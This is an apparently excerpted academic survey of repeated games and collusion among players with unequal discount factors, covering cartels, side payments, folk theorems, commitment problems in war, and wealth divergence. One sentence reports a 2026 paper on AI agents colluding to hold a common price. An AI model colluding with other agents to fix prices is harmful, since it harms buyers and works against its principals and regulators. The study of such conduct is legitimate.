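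Suppose that three firms have no production costs, that buyers want 10 − p units at a price of p, and that each firm can make at most 6 units. Any two firms can supply the whole market even at a price of zero, so a price war still leaves everyone without profit. At the monopoly price of 5, buyers want 5 units, which one firm can supply alone, so the average discount factor must be at least 0.67, as before. At a price of 2, buyers want 8 units, and an undercutting firm can supply only three-quarters of them. Each firm needs a share of only 0.75 × (1 − δ), so an average discount factor of 0.56 is enough. Firms whose discount factors average 0.6 can therefore hold the price at 2 but not at 5.

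Obara and Zincenko also show that unequal capacities can make collusion easier when discount factors differ. This is plausible, for example, when an impatient firm has a small plant, because it could gain little by undercutting the others.

The order in which firms set prices also matters. *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) models a market where some firms can publish their prices before others. If a leader publishes a price below the agreed one, a follower can undercut it within the same period, so leaders gain nothing by cheating and only followers need to be patient.

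This lets an agreement pay the impatient firms first without reserving a share for them later. Liu finds that the less patient firms start with the largest shares and gradually give them up, until only the most patient firm earns any profit. Two firms with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.6 can collude here, though they could not if both set prices at the same time. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the impatient firm takes the whole profit in the first period and the patient firm takes it in every later period. Their payoffs are worth 1 and 1.5, respectively. The impatient firm has no reason to cheat later, because the patient firm would see its price and undercut it at once.

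The result requires that followers can react before buyers do and that leaders cannot change a published price until the next period. If a leader could secretly discount its published price, it would be tempted to cheat in the same way as firms that set prices simultaneously.

### Side payments when costs also differ

Members can also shift the gains through side payments, which are transfers between members meant to keep the agreement attractive to the recipient. In Hattori's profit-sharing example with unit costs of 1 and 3, the low-cost firm's payment of about 28 per period was too small to keep a high-cost firm with a discount factor of 0.55 from undercutting.

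A larger payment solves the problem. The high-cost firm would earn 71.25 once by undercutting. With a discount factor of 0.55, it stays out of the market if it receives at least 71.25 × (1 − 0.55), or about 32 per period. The low-cost firm earns 90.25 per period as a monopolist and 34 in a price war. With a discount factor of 0.85, it would rather pay up to about 48 per period than let the agreement end. Any payment between 32 and 48 therefore keeps both firms in the agreement.

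Let δ_L be the low-cost firm's discount factor and δ_H the high-cost firm's. A payment that satisfies both firms exists if

56.25 × δ_L ≥ 71.25 × (1 − δ_H).

The left-hand side is the most the low-cost firm will pay, and the right-hand side is the least the high-cost firm will accept. If the costs were equal, the condition would reduce to an average discount factor of at least 0.5. With costs of 1 and 3, two equally patient firms each need a discount factor of about 0.56. Hattori concludes that a difference in costs makes collusion harder even when side payments are possible.

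Whether the two firms can agree also depends on which one is impatient. Suppose the low-cost firm has a discount factor of 0.8 and the high-cost firm has 0.3. The low-cost firm will pay at most 45, but the high-cost firm wants about 50, so there is no agreement. If the discount factors are swapped, the low-cost firm will pay up to about 17 and the high-cost firm will accept about 14. The average discount factor is 0.55 in both cases. In Obara and Zincenko's basic model, the average alone determines whether the firms can agree, because every firm gains the same by cheating and loses everything afterwards.

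The timing of the payment determines which firm has to be patient. So far, the low-cost firm has paid only after seeing that the other firm kept its price high. If it pays before the firms set prices, the high-cost firm can respond to a missed payment in the same period, so the low-cost firm complies at any discount factor. But the high-cost firm can now take the money and still undercut, so at the original payment of about 28, its critical discount factor rises from 0.61 to 0.72. Paying in advance suits an impatient payer with a patient partner, while an impatient recipient should be paid afterwards.

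### Why the same spread can be harmless or harmful

As the previous section described, Haag and Lagunoff found that a mean-preserving spread of discount factors never raises cooperation and often lowers it. Their result and Obara and Zincenko's are both correct, though they seem to conflict, because the two models assume different things about what members can offer one another. In Haag and Lagunoff's model, members can favour an impatient partner only by letting it contribute less, which reduces the group's total output. In Obara and Zincenko's, firms can shift market share among themselves without reducing the total.

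Side payments remove the conflict in Haag and Lagunoff's game. Without them, the impatient member of the earlier pair, with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.7, cooperated at a level of only 0.6.

Now suppose that both members cooperate fully, earning 2 each per period, and that the patient member pays the impatient member 0.8 at the end of each period in which the impatient member cooperated fully. The impatient member then gets 2.8 per period and the patient member gets 1.2. Complying is worth exactly 4 to each, which is what each could get by defecting, so full cooperation holds. Without side payments, the impatient member also got 2.8, but the patient member got only 0.8. Their combined payoff was 0.4 lower because the impatient member did not cooperate fully.

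The next table does the same for other pairs with an average of 0.5.

| Discount factors | Average cooperation without side payments | Payment that sustains full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0 | 1.8 |

With side payments, the spread in discount factors changes how much the patient member has to pay but not how much the two cooperate. However, the average discount factor in these examples is exactly 0.5, and if it were even slightly lower, no payment could satisfy both members.

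The disagreement also does not come from comparing a prisoner's dilemma with a market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models two sellers with equal costs and symmetric demand who try to hold a common price and cannot compensate each other. The price holds only if each seller's discount factor reaches the critical value, so a very patient seller cannot make up for an impatient one. Price-setting firms that cannot shift the gains are therefore in the same position as Haag and Lagunoff's members.

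### When shares cannot move

Sometimes members cannot divide what they are cooperating over. Suppose only one of two firms can have the whole market in each period, as when they bid for a single contract. When a firm is supposed to lose, the best it can expect is to win every later period, which is worth δ/(1 − δ). It could get 1 by undercutting, so it will wait only if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5. The pair with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.8 therefore cannot sustain an agreement, although it can when the firms are able to split the market. Drawing lots for each contract does not help if the loser can still undercut the winner after the draw. A side payment would help if the winner could be relied on to make it.

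In other markets, firms can't control how sales are divided among them. Hattori points out that retailers who post the same price cannot decide where customers shop. Some cartels find a way around this. Hattori cites work by Clark and Houde on a cartel of petrol stations in Canada, which let the stations with the lowest costs raise their prices last, so that they picked up extra customers while the others were already charging more.

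Antitrust law is a further obstacle. It generally prohibits side payments, and Hattori notes that they make the authorities more likely to detect a cartel. Even in Obara and Zincenko's model, where the firms don't pay each other, they have to communicate to divide the market. Firms that only follow each other's prices, without talking, may have no way to agree that one of them should have 75% of the sales.

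Members who do negotiate may fail to agree on the terms. Andersson quotes a survey of cartels by Levenstein and Suslow (2002), who found that bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes and were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine collusion. Unequal patience gives the members one more thing to argue about, and they may have to argue about it again if a member's patience changes, for instance when interest rates change.

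Doubts about the future also reduce what a patient member will concede. Suppose the pair with discount factors of 0.3 and 0.8 faces a 10% chance in each period that the market disappears. Their effective discount factors fall to 0.27 and 0.72, and the average falls to 0.495. The firms now need minimum shares of 0.73 and 0.28, which add up to slightly more than the whole market.

Finally, if impatient members receive concessions, every member has a reason to appear impatient. A firm with a discount factor of 0.6 needs only 40% of the market, but if its partner believes the figure is 0.3, it can ask for 70%. Harrington and Hattori both recognise this problem. A patient partner that believes every such claim will give up market share unnecessarily, but if it believes none of them, it may lose a member that was about to leave.

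## The case that different patience creates gains from trade

Two members who discount the future at different rates can both gain by trading payoffs over time. The more patient one accepts less early in return for more later. Cartels do this with market share when they give their impatient firms larger shares early on. More generally, Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, showed that two players with different discount factors can typically reach payoffs that no mix of one-period outcomes would give them.

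### Lending a prize

Suppose two players share a prize worth 1 in every period. The impatient player has a discount factor δ of 0.5, and the patient player has one of 0.9. Multiplying each player's discounted total by 1 − δ gives an average payoff per period, so a constant 0.5 per period averages 0.5 for either player. If the players split the prize in fixed proportions, or draw lots for it with the same odds in every period, their expected averages add up to 1.

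Now suppose the impatient player takes the first three prizes and the patient player takes the rest. The impatient player averages 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the patient player averages 0.9³ = 0.729. These add up to 1.604, and both players prefer this plan to an equal split.

The patient player has in effect made a loan. A claim to every prize from the fourth period on is worth only 0.125 to the impatient player but 0.729 to the patient one, so both gain when the impatient player sells it to the patient one. Two equally patient players would value that claim equally and gain nothing by trading it. Their averages add up to 1 regardless of the order in which they take the prizes.

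The gain grows with the difference in patience. In the table below, each pair's discount factors average 0.7, and the impatient player takes the number of early prizes that maximizes the sum.

| Discount factors | Early prizes | Impatient player's average | Patient player's average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | any number | – | – | 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 1.60 |
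| 0.45 and 0.95 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.77 |

A mean-preserving spread therefore helps here, but not in Haag and Lagunoff's model, where members cannot trade payoffs across periods. The table shows only what the players could achieve if both kept to the plan.

If both players could borrow and lend at the same interest rate, they would have no reason to lend to each other, because a player who wanted money early could borrow it from a bank. According to Dasgupta and Ghosh, Lehrer and Pauzner answer this objection by saying that players with different financial standing may face different interest rates.

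Longer relationships make more such trades possible. Chen and Fujishige (2013), in *On the feasible payoff set of two-player repeated games with unequal discounting*, found that the set of payoffs two players could reach generally grows with the number of periods. But if the players know the final date, they may not be able to rely on repayment.

Players with the same discount factor can also gain from trade if they weigh the same dates differently. Kim and Morooka (2024), in *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games*, study organisations in which members serve fixed terms and newcomers replace them at staggered dates. Suppose an organisation has two members and a prize worth 1 in each stage. Each member serves one stage as the junior and the next as the senior, giving the first stage a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5. If the junior always takes the prize, every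 member averages 1/1.5, or 0.67, instead of the 0.5 from an equal split. If the second stage has a weight of 0.9, the average falls to 0.53, because more patient members care less about which stage they are paid in.

### What the borrower must keep

A loan works only if the borrower stays after receiving it. Suppose each player can secure 0.2 per period whatever the other does (its minmax payoff). When the players agree on the plan above, the impatient player expects an average of 0.875, well above 0.2. But from the fourth period on it expects nothing from the plan, which is less than its minmax payoff, so it leaves.

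To prevent this, the patient player has to let the impatient player keep 0.2 in every later period. The impatient player then averages 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9, and the patient player averages 0.729 × 0.8 = 0.583. Both still do better than under an equal split. But these payments lower the patient player's average by 0.146 and raise the impatient player's by only 0.025, because they come late, and the impatient player hardly values late payments.

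An agreement must therefore be worth at least the minmax payoff to each player at every date, not only at the start. Sugaya (2015), in *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs*, calls payoffs that meet this test sequentially individually rational. The ordinary folk theorem does not hold for players with different discount factors. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many plans that give both players more than their minmax payoffs at the start cannot be equilibria, no matter how patient the players are.

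An argument in Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof shows why more patience does not help. If we value the impatient player's stream of payoffs with the patient player's discount factor, it is still worth at least 0.2, because the impatient player expects an average of at least 0.2 from every date onwards. The two players' payoffs add up to 1 in every period, so the patient player cannot average more than 0.8. A plan that gives both players 0.85 is feasible if their discount factors are far enough apart, but no equilibrium achieves it.

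The impatient player's average payoff has no such ceiling below 1. It can average almost the whole prize if it takes enough of the early payoffs, while the patient player waits for a long later stretch in which the impatient player keeps only its 0.2.

### Why theorists shorten the periods

A floor of 0.2 is enough only if the impatient player cannot gain by cheating before it is punished. Suppose either player can seize the whole prize for one period and then gets only 0.2 per period. The impatient player's discounted average payoff from doing this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so it has to keep at least 0.6 per period after the loan. The cartel floor of 1 − δ comes from the same calculation with a minmax payoff of zero.

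Lehrer and Pauzner study what happens as the periods get shorter while each player's valuation of a payoff one unit of time later stays fixed. Both discount factors per period then approach 1, but the ratio of their logarithms, which measures relative patience, stays the same. In the example that ratio is about 6.6.

The next table applies this to the prize. The impatient player takes everything for the first three units of time and then keeps just enough that it would not gain by seizing the prize.

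| Length of a period | Discount factors per period | Share the impatient player must keep | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.95 and 0.29 |
| 1/10 | 0.933 and 0.990 | 0.25 | 0.91 and 0.54 |
| 1/100 | 0.993 and 0.999 | 0.21 | 0.90 and 0.58 |

As the periods shorten, a player who cheats holds the prize for less time before the other player responds. The share that the impatient player must keep falls toward 0.2 but never below it. The value of the loan does not change, because the players' discounting still differs by the same amount per unit of time. If the discount factors instead became equal as they approached 1, the gains from trade would disappear.

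In this limit, Lehrer and Pauzner's two players can sustain essentially all sequentially individually rational payoffs. This folk theorem covers a different set of payoffs from the ordinary one. Trade adds payoffs that no mix of one-period payoffs can reach, but the borrower's floor rules out some of the payoffs that trade makes feasible.

### Rewards that only one player values

In Fudenberg and Maskin's matching game, all three players always receive the same payoff, so any reward for punishing a defector also goes to the defector. Different discount factors can avoid this problem, because players who get the same payoff in each period can still value its timing differently. Suppose the defector has a discount factor of 0.5 and the punisher has 0.9. If both receive 1 now and nothing afterwards, the defector's discounted average payoff is 0.5 and the punisher's is 0.1. If both receive 0.5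 in every period, both average 0.5. Switching from the first stream to the second raises the punisher's payoff fivefold and leaves the defector's unchanged. If the punisher is the impatient one, moving payoffs earlier has a similar effect.

*On the folk theorem with one-dimensional payoffs and different discount factors* (Guéron, Lamadon and Thomas, 2011) proved a folk theorem for the matching game with players who differ in patience. *A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Takahashi, 2012) extended the result to general games with any number of players. The extension requires that no two players have equivalent preferences over whole streams of payoffs. Two players with identical interests in every period can meet this condition if their patience differs.

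These results assume that everyone sees what everyone else did. Sugaya proved a folk theorem for players who see only a noisy public signal, under the same conditions that Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin used for equally patient players. The signal must show which of two players is more likely to have deviated. It must also show whether each of the other players is doing its part while the group is punishing a member. Players' payoffs must also be able to vary independently within a single period.

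Unequal patience therefore does not require better monitoring, at least in the limit. Sugaya leaves open whether the theorem still holds under noise when players' interests coincide in each period, as in the matching game.

When signals are noisy, shortening the periods may also make cheating harder to detect in practice. A day's sales usually reveal less about a rival's secret discount than a month's sales do. Sugaya notes that the limit can represent more frequent interaction only if each period's signal remains as informative as before.

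Noise complicates the mathematics because shifting future payoffs between players changes their combined present payoff. If a player with a discount factor of 0.5 gives up 0.1 of its average future payoff to a player with a discount factor of 0.9, the first loses 0.05 today and the second gains 0.09. The players would like to repeat this until the first reaches its floor, but working out how far they can go requires knowing the whole set of equilibrium payoffs in advance. Sugaya's proof identifies this set but does not provide strategies for reaching it.

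### A turnpike in a prisoner's dilemma

Dasgupta and Ghosh do construct such strategies, for games in which players see each other's actions. They illustrate their results with a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' payoffs differ. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 defects | 4, 2 | 9, 0 |
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 7 | 5, 5 |

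The minmax payoffs are 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. If they are equally patient, player 1 can average at most 7.4, because any more would leave player 2 with less than 2.

Now suppose that player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and player 2 has 0.99. For thirteen periods, player 1 defects and gets 9 per period, while player 2 cooperates and gets 0. From then on, both cooperate and get 5 each per period. Player 1 averages 9 − 4 × 0.9¹³ = 7.98, and player 2 averages 5 × 0.99¹³ = 4.39. Without trade over time, if player 1 averaged 7.98, player 2 could average no more than 1.27.

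Grim trigger sustains this plan. In the first phase, player 1 has no reason to defect because it is already getting its highest payoff. Player 2 could get 2 forever by defecting but expects 4.39 by waiting. Once both players are supposed to cooperate, player 1 needs a discount factor of at least (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 0.8, which it has. Trading over time does not lower this requirement, so a player 1 with a discount factor of 0.7 would take its highest payoff for the first thirteen periods and defect in the fourteenth.

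Plans of this kind have two phases. In the first, the players' continuation payoffs lie outside the range that one-period mixes can provide. Here player 1's payoff falls from 7.98 to 5 while player 2's rises from 4.39 to 5. In the second phase, which lasts forever, the payoffs stay within that range. Dasgupta and Ghosh call the first phase the turnpike, after the toll road, because the players travel along it to reach an ordinary agreement.

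For games where punishers suffer too, Dasgupta and Ghosh adapt Fudenberg and Maskin's strategy, which punishes a deviator for a fixed number of periods and rewards the punishers. In their version, play returns after the punishment to the point on the turnpike where the player deviated, and the punishers receive their reward only once the turnpike ends.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the players must return to the same point in the turnpike after a punishment. Player 2 gets 0 in each period of the turnpike but 2 in each period of mutual defection. If periods of punishment counted towards the thirteen, player 2 would defect at once and collect 2 per period until it was time to cooperate. When the count stops during punishment, defecting only postpones the larger payoffs.

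The reward at the end of the turnpike keeps its present value as the players become more patient, even though the turnpike gets longer. If each period were a tenth as long, player 1 would need about 130 periods of defecting to get the same average, but each period would be discounted less. The loss from a fixed number of punishment periods shrinks as patience grows, so the reward eventually outweighs it.

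Dasgupta and Ghosh's method also shows which payoffs are possible for some pair of discount factors. If player 2 is sufficiently more patient, player 1 can average anything between 4 and 9, and player 2 anything between 2 and 5.4. If player 1 is sufficiently more patient, it can average at most 7.4 and player 2 at most 7. No pair of discount factors lets player 1 average more than 7.4 while player 2 averages more than 5.4.

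The more patient player has the lower payoff ceiling relative to its highest one-period payoff. A three-player game in Dasgupta and Ghosh shows the same pattern. Each player chooses "right" or "wrong". If only one player chooses "right", that player gets 2 and the other two lose 0.5 each. Otherwise, everyone gets 0. Each player's minmax payoff is 0, and the group's total payoff never exceeds 1 in any period.

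| Player | Upper limit on its average payoff |
|---|---|
| Least patient | 2 |
| Middle | 1.5 |
| Most patient | 1 |

The least patient player can stand out in the early periods while the others wait. After that, it must still expect at least 0. The middle player can then get up to 1.5, since the most patient player can accept losing 0.5 for a while. In the long run neither of the other two will accept less than 0, so the most patient player can get at most 1. Averages of 1.9, 1.4 and 0.9 are possible, but only in that order from the least to the most patient player. Averages of 0.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are impossible in any order, because only one player can average more than 1.5.

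For more modest agreements, differences in patience matter little. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider payoffs strictly inside the range of one-period mixes and above everyone's minmax payoff. If their construction sustains such payoffs when all players share a discount factor of, say, 0.9, the players can also sustain them when everyone's discount factor is at least 0.9, however much the factors differ. The weakest-member argument is therefore right that a member can be too impatient, but unequal patience does not undermine these agreements when all members are patient enough.

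### Prizes that nobody can split

The players may find it hard to achieve a particular division of the gains. Lehrer and Pauzner assumed that players could base their actions on a shared random device, such as a public coin toss. If a plan gives the patient player slightly too little, the players can correct this by using the device to choose a different plan with a small probability. Salonen and Vartiainen (2008), in *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors*, showed that removing this device makes a large difference.

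They study an indivisible prize that goes to one of two players in each period, without lotteries. With the discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 from the first example, the impatient player can take the first three prizes and leave the rest to the patient player, for averages of 0.875 and 0.729. If the patient player insists on slightly more than 0.729, it must receive one of the first three prizes, because it already has all the later ones. The impatient player loses least by giving up the third. It can take the fourth in return, but the patient player then can't give up another prize for twenty periods without falling below its demand. The impatient player's best average drops from 0.875 to about 0.8125, however small the extra demand was.

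Salonen and Vartiainen prove that such jumps occur all along the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which neither player can gain without the other losing. This holds whenever the discount factors are unequal and the patient player's is at least 0.5. For some pairs, including 0.7 and 0.55, the attainable payoffs are isolated points. The patient player can still compute its best plan for a given minimum payoff to the other, but the impatient player's best plan is very hard to compute because it is so sensitive to what the patient player demands. Salonen and Vartiainen remark that it is not obvious how players would bargain over such a frontier.

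A divisible prize or a side payment would remove the jumps. In *Self-accessibility and repeated games with asymmetric discounting*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2022) show how players who have neither can avoid the problem by aiming for payoffs that are not on the edge. In each period, the players choose an outcome that keeps what they are still owed close to the original target. Dasgupta and Ghosh call a set of payoffs self-accessible if the players can always do this without leaving the set.

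The method is easiest to see with equal discount factors. Suppose the two players in the prisoner's dilemma want average payoffs of 5.7 and 4.125. A lottery could provide these by choosing (5, 5) with a probability of 82.5% and (9, 0) otherwise. Without a lottery, and with a common discount factor of 0.75, they can play (5, 5) three times, (9, 0) once, (5, 5) twice, (9, 0) once, and so on. After each period, they recalculate the payoffs still owed and use them to choose the next outcome. Dasgupta and Ghosh calculate that a discount factor of about 0.73 is enough to keep both players from cheating at any point.

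When discount factors differ, the same approach works for any target strictly inside the range of one-period mixes, provided the players are patient enough. Agreements that give up a little of the potential gain are therefore easier to construct than efficient ones.

### Finding a plan and relying on it

Like the ordinary folk theorem, these results show that equilibria exist, not that the players will find one. Unequal patience adds equilibria, which gives the players more to disagree about, including how long the first phase should last.

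To sustain payoffs outside the ordinary range, Dasgupta and Ghosh start from the payoffs and look for discount factors that make them possible, but real members already have their discount factors and want to know which payoffs they can achieve. Dasgupta and Ghosh describe this as a hard computational problem that remains open. People may still manage with simple plans, as they did in a laboratory experiment in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2024), where the impatient players often got the higher payoffs first.

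Even a plan that both players understand exposes the lender to risk. In the thirteen-period plan, suppose player 1's discount factor falls below 0.8 just before the fourteenth period. Player 1 then cheats, and both defect from then on. Player 2 averages 1.74 over the whole relationship, less than the 2 it would have got by never cooperating. An agreement with constant terms limits this loss because neither player builds up a large claim on the other.

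A chance that the relationship ends has a similar effect. If that chance is 6% in each period, the effective discount factors fall to 0.846 and 0.931. Player 2 then expects an average of only 1.96 from the plan and refuses it, even though player 1, the borrower, would have cooperated when its turn came. The players can still trade if they shorten the first phase to six periods. Player 2 then gets an average of 3.25 and player 1 gets 7.53, slightly more than the 7.4 it could get with an equally patient partner.

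## The case that unequal growth breaks agreements

Growth can strengthen an agreement or break it, depending on what is growing. If the common stakes grow, every member's effective discount factor rises. But if only one owner's fleet in a shared fishery is growing, then each year that owner could do better by fishing alone, and the others would do worse competing against it. This unequal growth changes what each member could get by leaving, even if nobody's patience changes.

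### Why a growing member cannot promise to stay generous

Political scientists developed this argument to explain why states fight wars when a settlement would have left both better off. In the model from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), two states divide something worth 1 in every period. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war decides the division from then on. The rising state's chance of winning goes up after the first period and stays up.

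Because war is costly, both states would always prefer some peaceful division to fighting. But the rising state cannot bind itself to that division. Once it is stronger, it will demand the most that the declining state would concede rather than fight, and both states know this in advance. The most the rising state can do is hand over everything there is to divide today. If that does not make up for the worse terms later, the declining state attacks while its chances are still good.

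This is a commitment problem, and it can arise even when both sides correctly judge each other's strength and intentions. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival had grown, even if it expects no later attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same reasoning applies well beyond war, whenever members share a flow of benefits, cannot commit to future divisions, and can use their power to lock in a share, though doing so destroys some of the total. His examples include coups, civil wars and governments that insulate a policy from their successors. A member that leaves a coalition and takes some of its assets is in a similar position.

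### How large a shift the agreement can survive

Suppose two members divide a value of 1 in every period, and the declining member can break away. Breaking away destroys a fraction f of all present and future value and gives that member a share p of the rest. Leaving now is therefore worth (1 − f)p_now/(1 − δ).

If it stays, it can get at most 1 today. From the next period on, the rising member leaves it only as much as it could get by breaking away then, which is worth (1 − f)p_next/(1 − δ) at that date. The declining member therefore leaves if

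(1 − f)(p_now − δp_next)/(1 − δ) > 1.

The left-hand side is the payment it needs today to stay in the agreement, and the right-hand side is the total amount available for that payment.

Let f be 0.1 and δ be 0.9, and suppose the share that the declining member could secure falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Leaving is then worth 5.4 to that member, while staying is worth at most 4.24. To stay, it would need 2.16 today, which is more than twice the amount available to share, so it breaks away. If its share falls only to 0.58, it needs 0.70 today, which the rising member can give it.

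With a discount factor of 0.5, even the fall to 0.4 does not break the agreement, because the declining member needs only 0.72 today. In this example, the agreement fails when δ is above about 0.72, so cooperation has a maximum discount factor rather than the minimum it had in the prisoner's dilemma. An impatient member gives most weight to today's payment, which can be generous, while a patient one gives more weight to the long period of worse terms that follows.

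Fearon and Powell assume that both sides have the same discount factor, but this condition depends only on the declining member's. So if two members have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the agreement survives the large fall when the impatient member is declining and breaks when the patient member is declining. When it breaks, the more patient member ends it, which is the opposite of what happens when the temptation is a quick gain from cheating.

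Powell's own condition is harder to meet. The calculation above gives the rising member everything that the two save by avoiding a break. Powell asks instead how much the rising member could credibly promise. It would never accept less than it could get by breaking away itself, which in the example is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 per period after the shift. That leaves up to 0.46 for the declining member, compared with 0.36 before. A break is certain only if

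(1 − f)(p_now − δp_next)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δf/(1 − δ).

The table compares what the declining member needs today with the limit on the right-hand side of Powell's condition.

| Fall in the share it could secure | Discount factor | What it needs today | Powell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.26 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.16 | 1.9 |
| 0.6 to 0.58 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 1.9 |
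| 0.6 to 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 4.2 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the large fall breaks the agreement under either condition. At 0.8, the declining member needs more than 1 but less than Powell's limit, so the outcome depends on how the two divide the savings from staying together. Powell notes that a state with more bargaining power has a greater cushion against adverse shifts.

The two conditions differ most for very patient members. As δ approaches 1, Powell's condition requires a fall greater than f/(1 − f), or about 0.11 in this example, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.58 never makes a break certain. But if the rising member takes all the savings, the same fall breaks the agreement once δ exceeds about 0.96. The claim that patience destabilises agreements is therefore most secure for large, fast shifts.

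Fearon's formula gives similar results. It predicts war if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is what a war costs the declining state. If the chance rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and δ is 0.9, war follows unless it would cost the declining state at least 14 times what there is to divide in one period. With δ at 0.5, the left-hand side is negative, so there is no war even if fighting costs nothing.

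Growth of the common stakes can make matters worse because it has the same effect as greater patience. With a discount factor of 0.7, a member facing the fall from 0.6 to 0.4 needs 0.96 of today's stakes, which the other member can just provide. If the stakes also grow by 25% per period, the effective discount factor rises to 0.875. The declining member then needs 1.8 times today's stakes, which is above Powell's limit of 1.7.

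Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested Fearon's model in the laboratory. Pairs of subjects bargained repeatedly over a resource. If one rejected an offer, a costly lottery gave the whole resource to one player, and the players' chances of winning it changed over time. Tingley varied the probability that play would continue, and with it the effective discount factor. A higher probability of continuing led to more breakdowns, especially once subjects had experience with the game.

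### Whether leaving secures anything

The condition assumes that a member can secure its share by breaking away. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard argument does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. If the rising member survives the break and keeps growing, it can make the same demands a year later. Leaving is worthwhile only if it has a lasting effect, such as eliminating the rival or taking assets that the rival cannot win back. Cutting its price alone gives a cartel member no such lasting effect.

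A price war can have a lasting effect if it bankrupts the other firm. Wiseman (2017), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, modelled firms whose financial strength varies at random. The stronger firm is more likely to survive a price war. Suppose the stronger of two firms would win 70% of the time. If both are very patient, each can wait until it is the stronger one, start a price war and expect about 70% of the monopoly profit. No division of the market can give both firms that much, so the firm that is stronger today starts the war at once, before its advantage disappears.

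Wiseman finds that, under certain conditions, including no entry by new firms, every Nash equilibrium among sufficiently patient firms begins with a price war that continues until at most one firm is left. The weaker firm would be willing to promise its rival a large share of future profits to prevent the war, but it would not keep the promise after becoming the stronger one. The folk theorem does not apply because a bankrupt firm can neither reward nor punish its rivals.

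Wiseman cites a price war over steamboat traffic between New Jersey and Manhattan from 1824 to 1826. At one point, the well-financed Union Line, run by Cornelius Vanderbilt, charged passengers nothing and gave them dinner. Its poorer competitor eventually collapsed. Many industries, however, keep several firms for long periods, and Wiseman's model can explain this in two ways. The firms may be too impatient for distant monopoly profits to justify the losses of a price war, or a single survivor might attract new entrants that would not dare to challenge several firms at once.

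Bankruptcy must also remove a firm from the market. Wiseman notes that it did not do so in the American railroad cartel of the 1880s. Courts relieved bankrupt railroads of most of their fixed costs and told them to cut prices to attract business, so a bankrupt railroad remained a rival, with lower costs than before.

Differences in patience can lead to a similar result without any change in financial strength. Coloma's *An Integrated Model of Predation and Collusion* finds that a firm tries to drive out its rival when it has a high discount factor and the rival has a low one. The patient firm in Obara and Zincenko's model kept its impatient partner by giving up market share, but a patient firm may prefer to eliminate such a partner if it can do so at a tolerable cost.

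For wars between states, the evidence suggests that shifts in power contribute to conflict but seldom cause it alone. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing military strength, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon notes that the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He concludes that the fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war by itself.

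### How patience itself produces unequal growth

So far, the members' strength has changed for reasons outside the model, but differences in patience can also change it, because patient members save more. In 1928, the economist Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differ in patience would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. Becker formalised the idea in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger proved a strong version for households that cannot borrow, in which the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

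The simplest case is two members who live off their invested wealth and earn the same return. Both have log utility, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. A member with discount factor δ then spends a fraction 1 − δ of its wealth each period and invests the rest. If every unit invested becomes R units, the member's wealth grows by a factor of Rδ per period. The ratio of the two members' wealth therefore grows by a factor of δ₁/δ₂ per period, whatever the return.

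With discount factors of 0.98 and 0.95, that factor is about 1.032. If the members start out equally rich, the patient one is twice as rich as the other after about 22 periods and 22 times as rich after 100. At a return of 4%, the patient member's wealth grows by about 1.9% per period while the other's shrinks by 1.2%. According to the economist Hayashi, the standard savings model generally implies this split at a constant interest rate, with some households' wealth shrinking towards zero or subsistence level and others' growing without limit.

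In a whole economy, the return falls as capital accumulates. In the long run, it is just high enough for the most patient member to maintain its wealth. If that member's discount factor is 0.98, the return is about 2%, and the member with a discount factor of 0.95 loses about 3% of its wealth per period.

These models leave out much that affects real wealth. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, for example, Bouché and Pakhnin let new people enter the economy without wealth and find that less patient people may then keep some of the capital.

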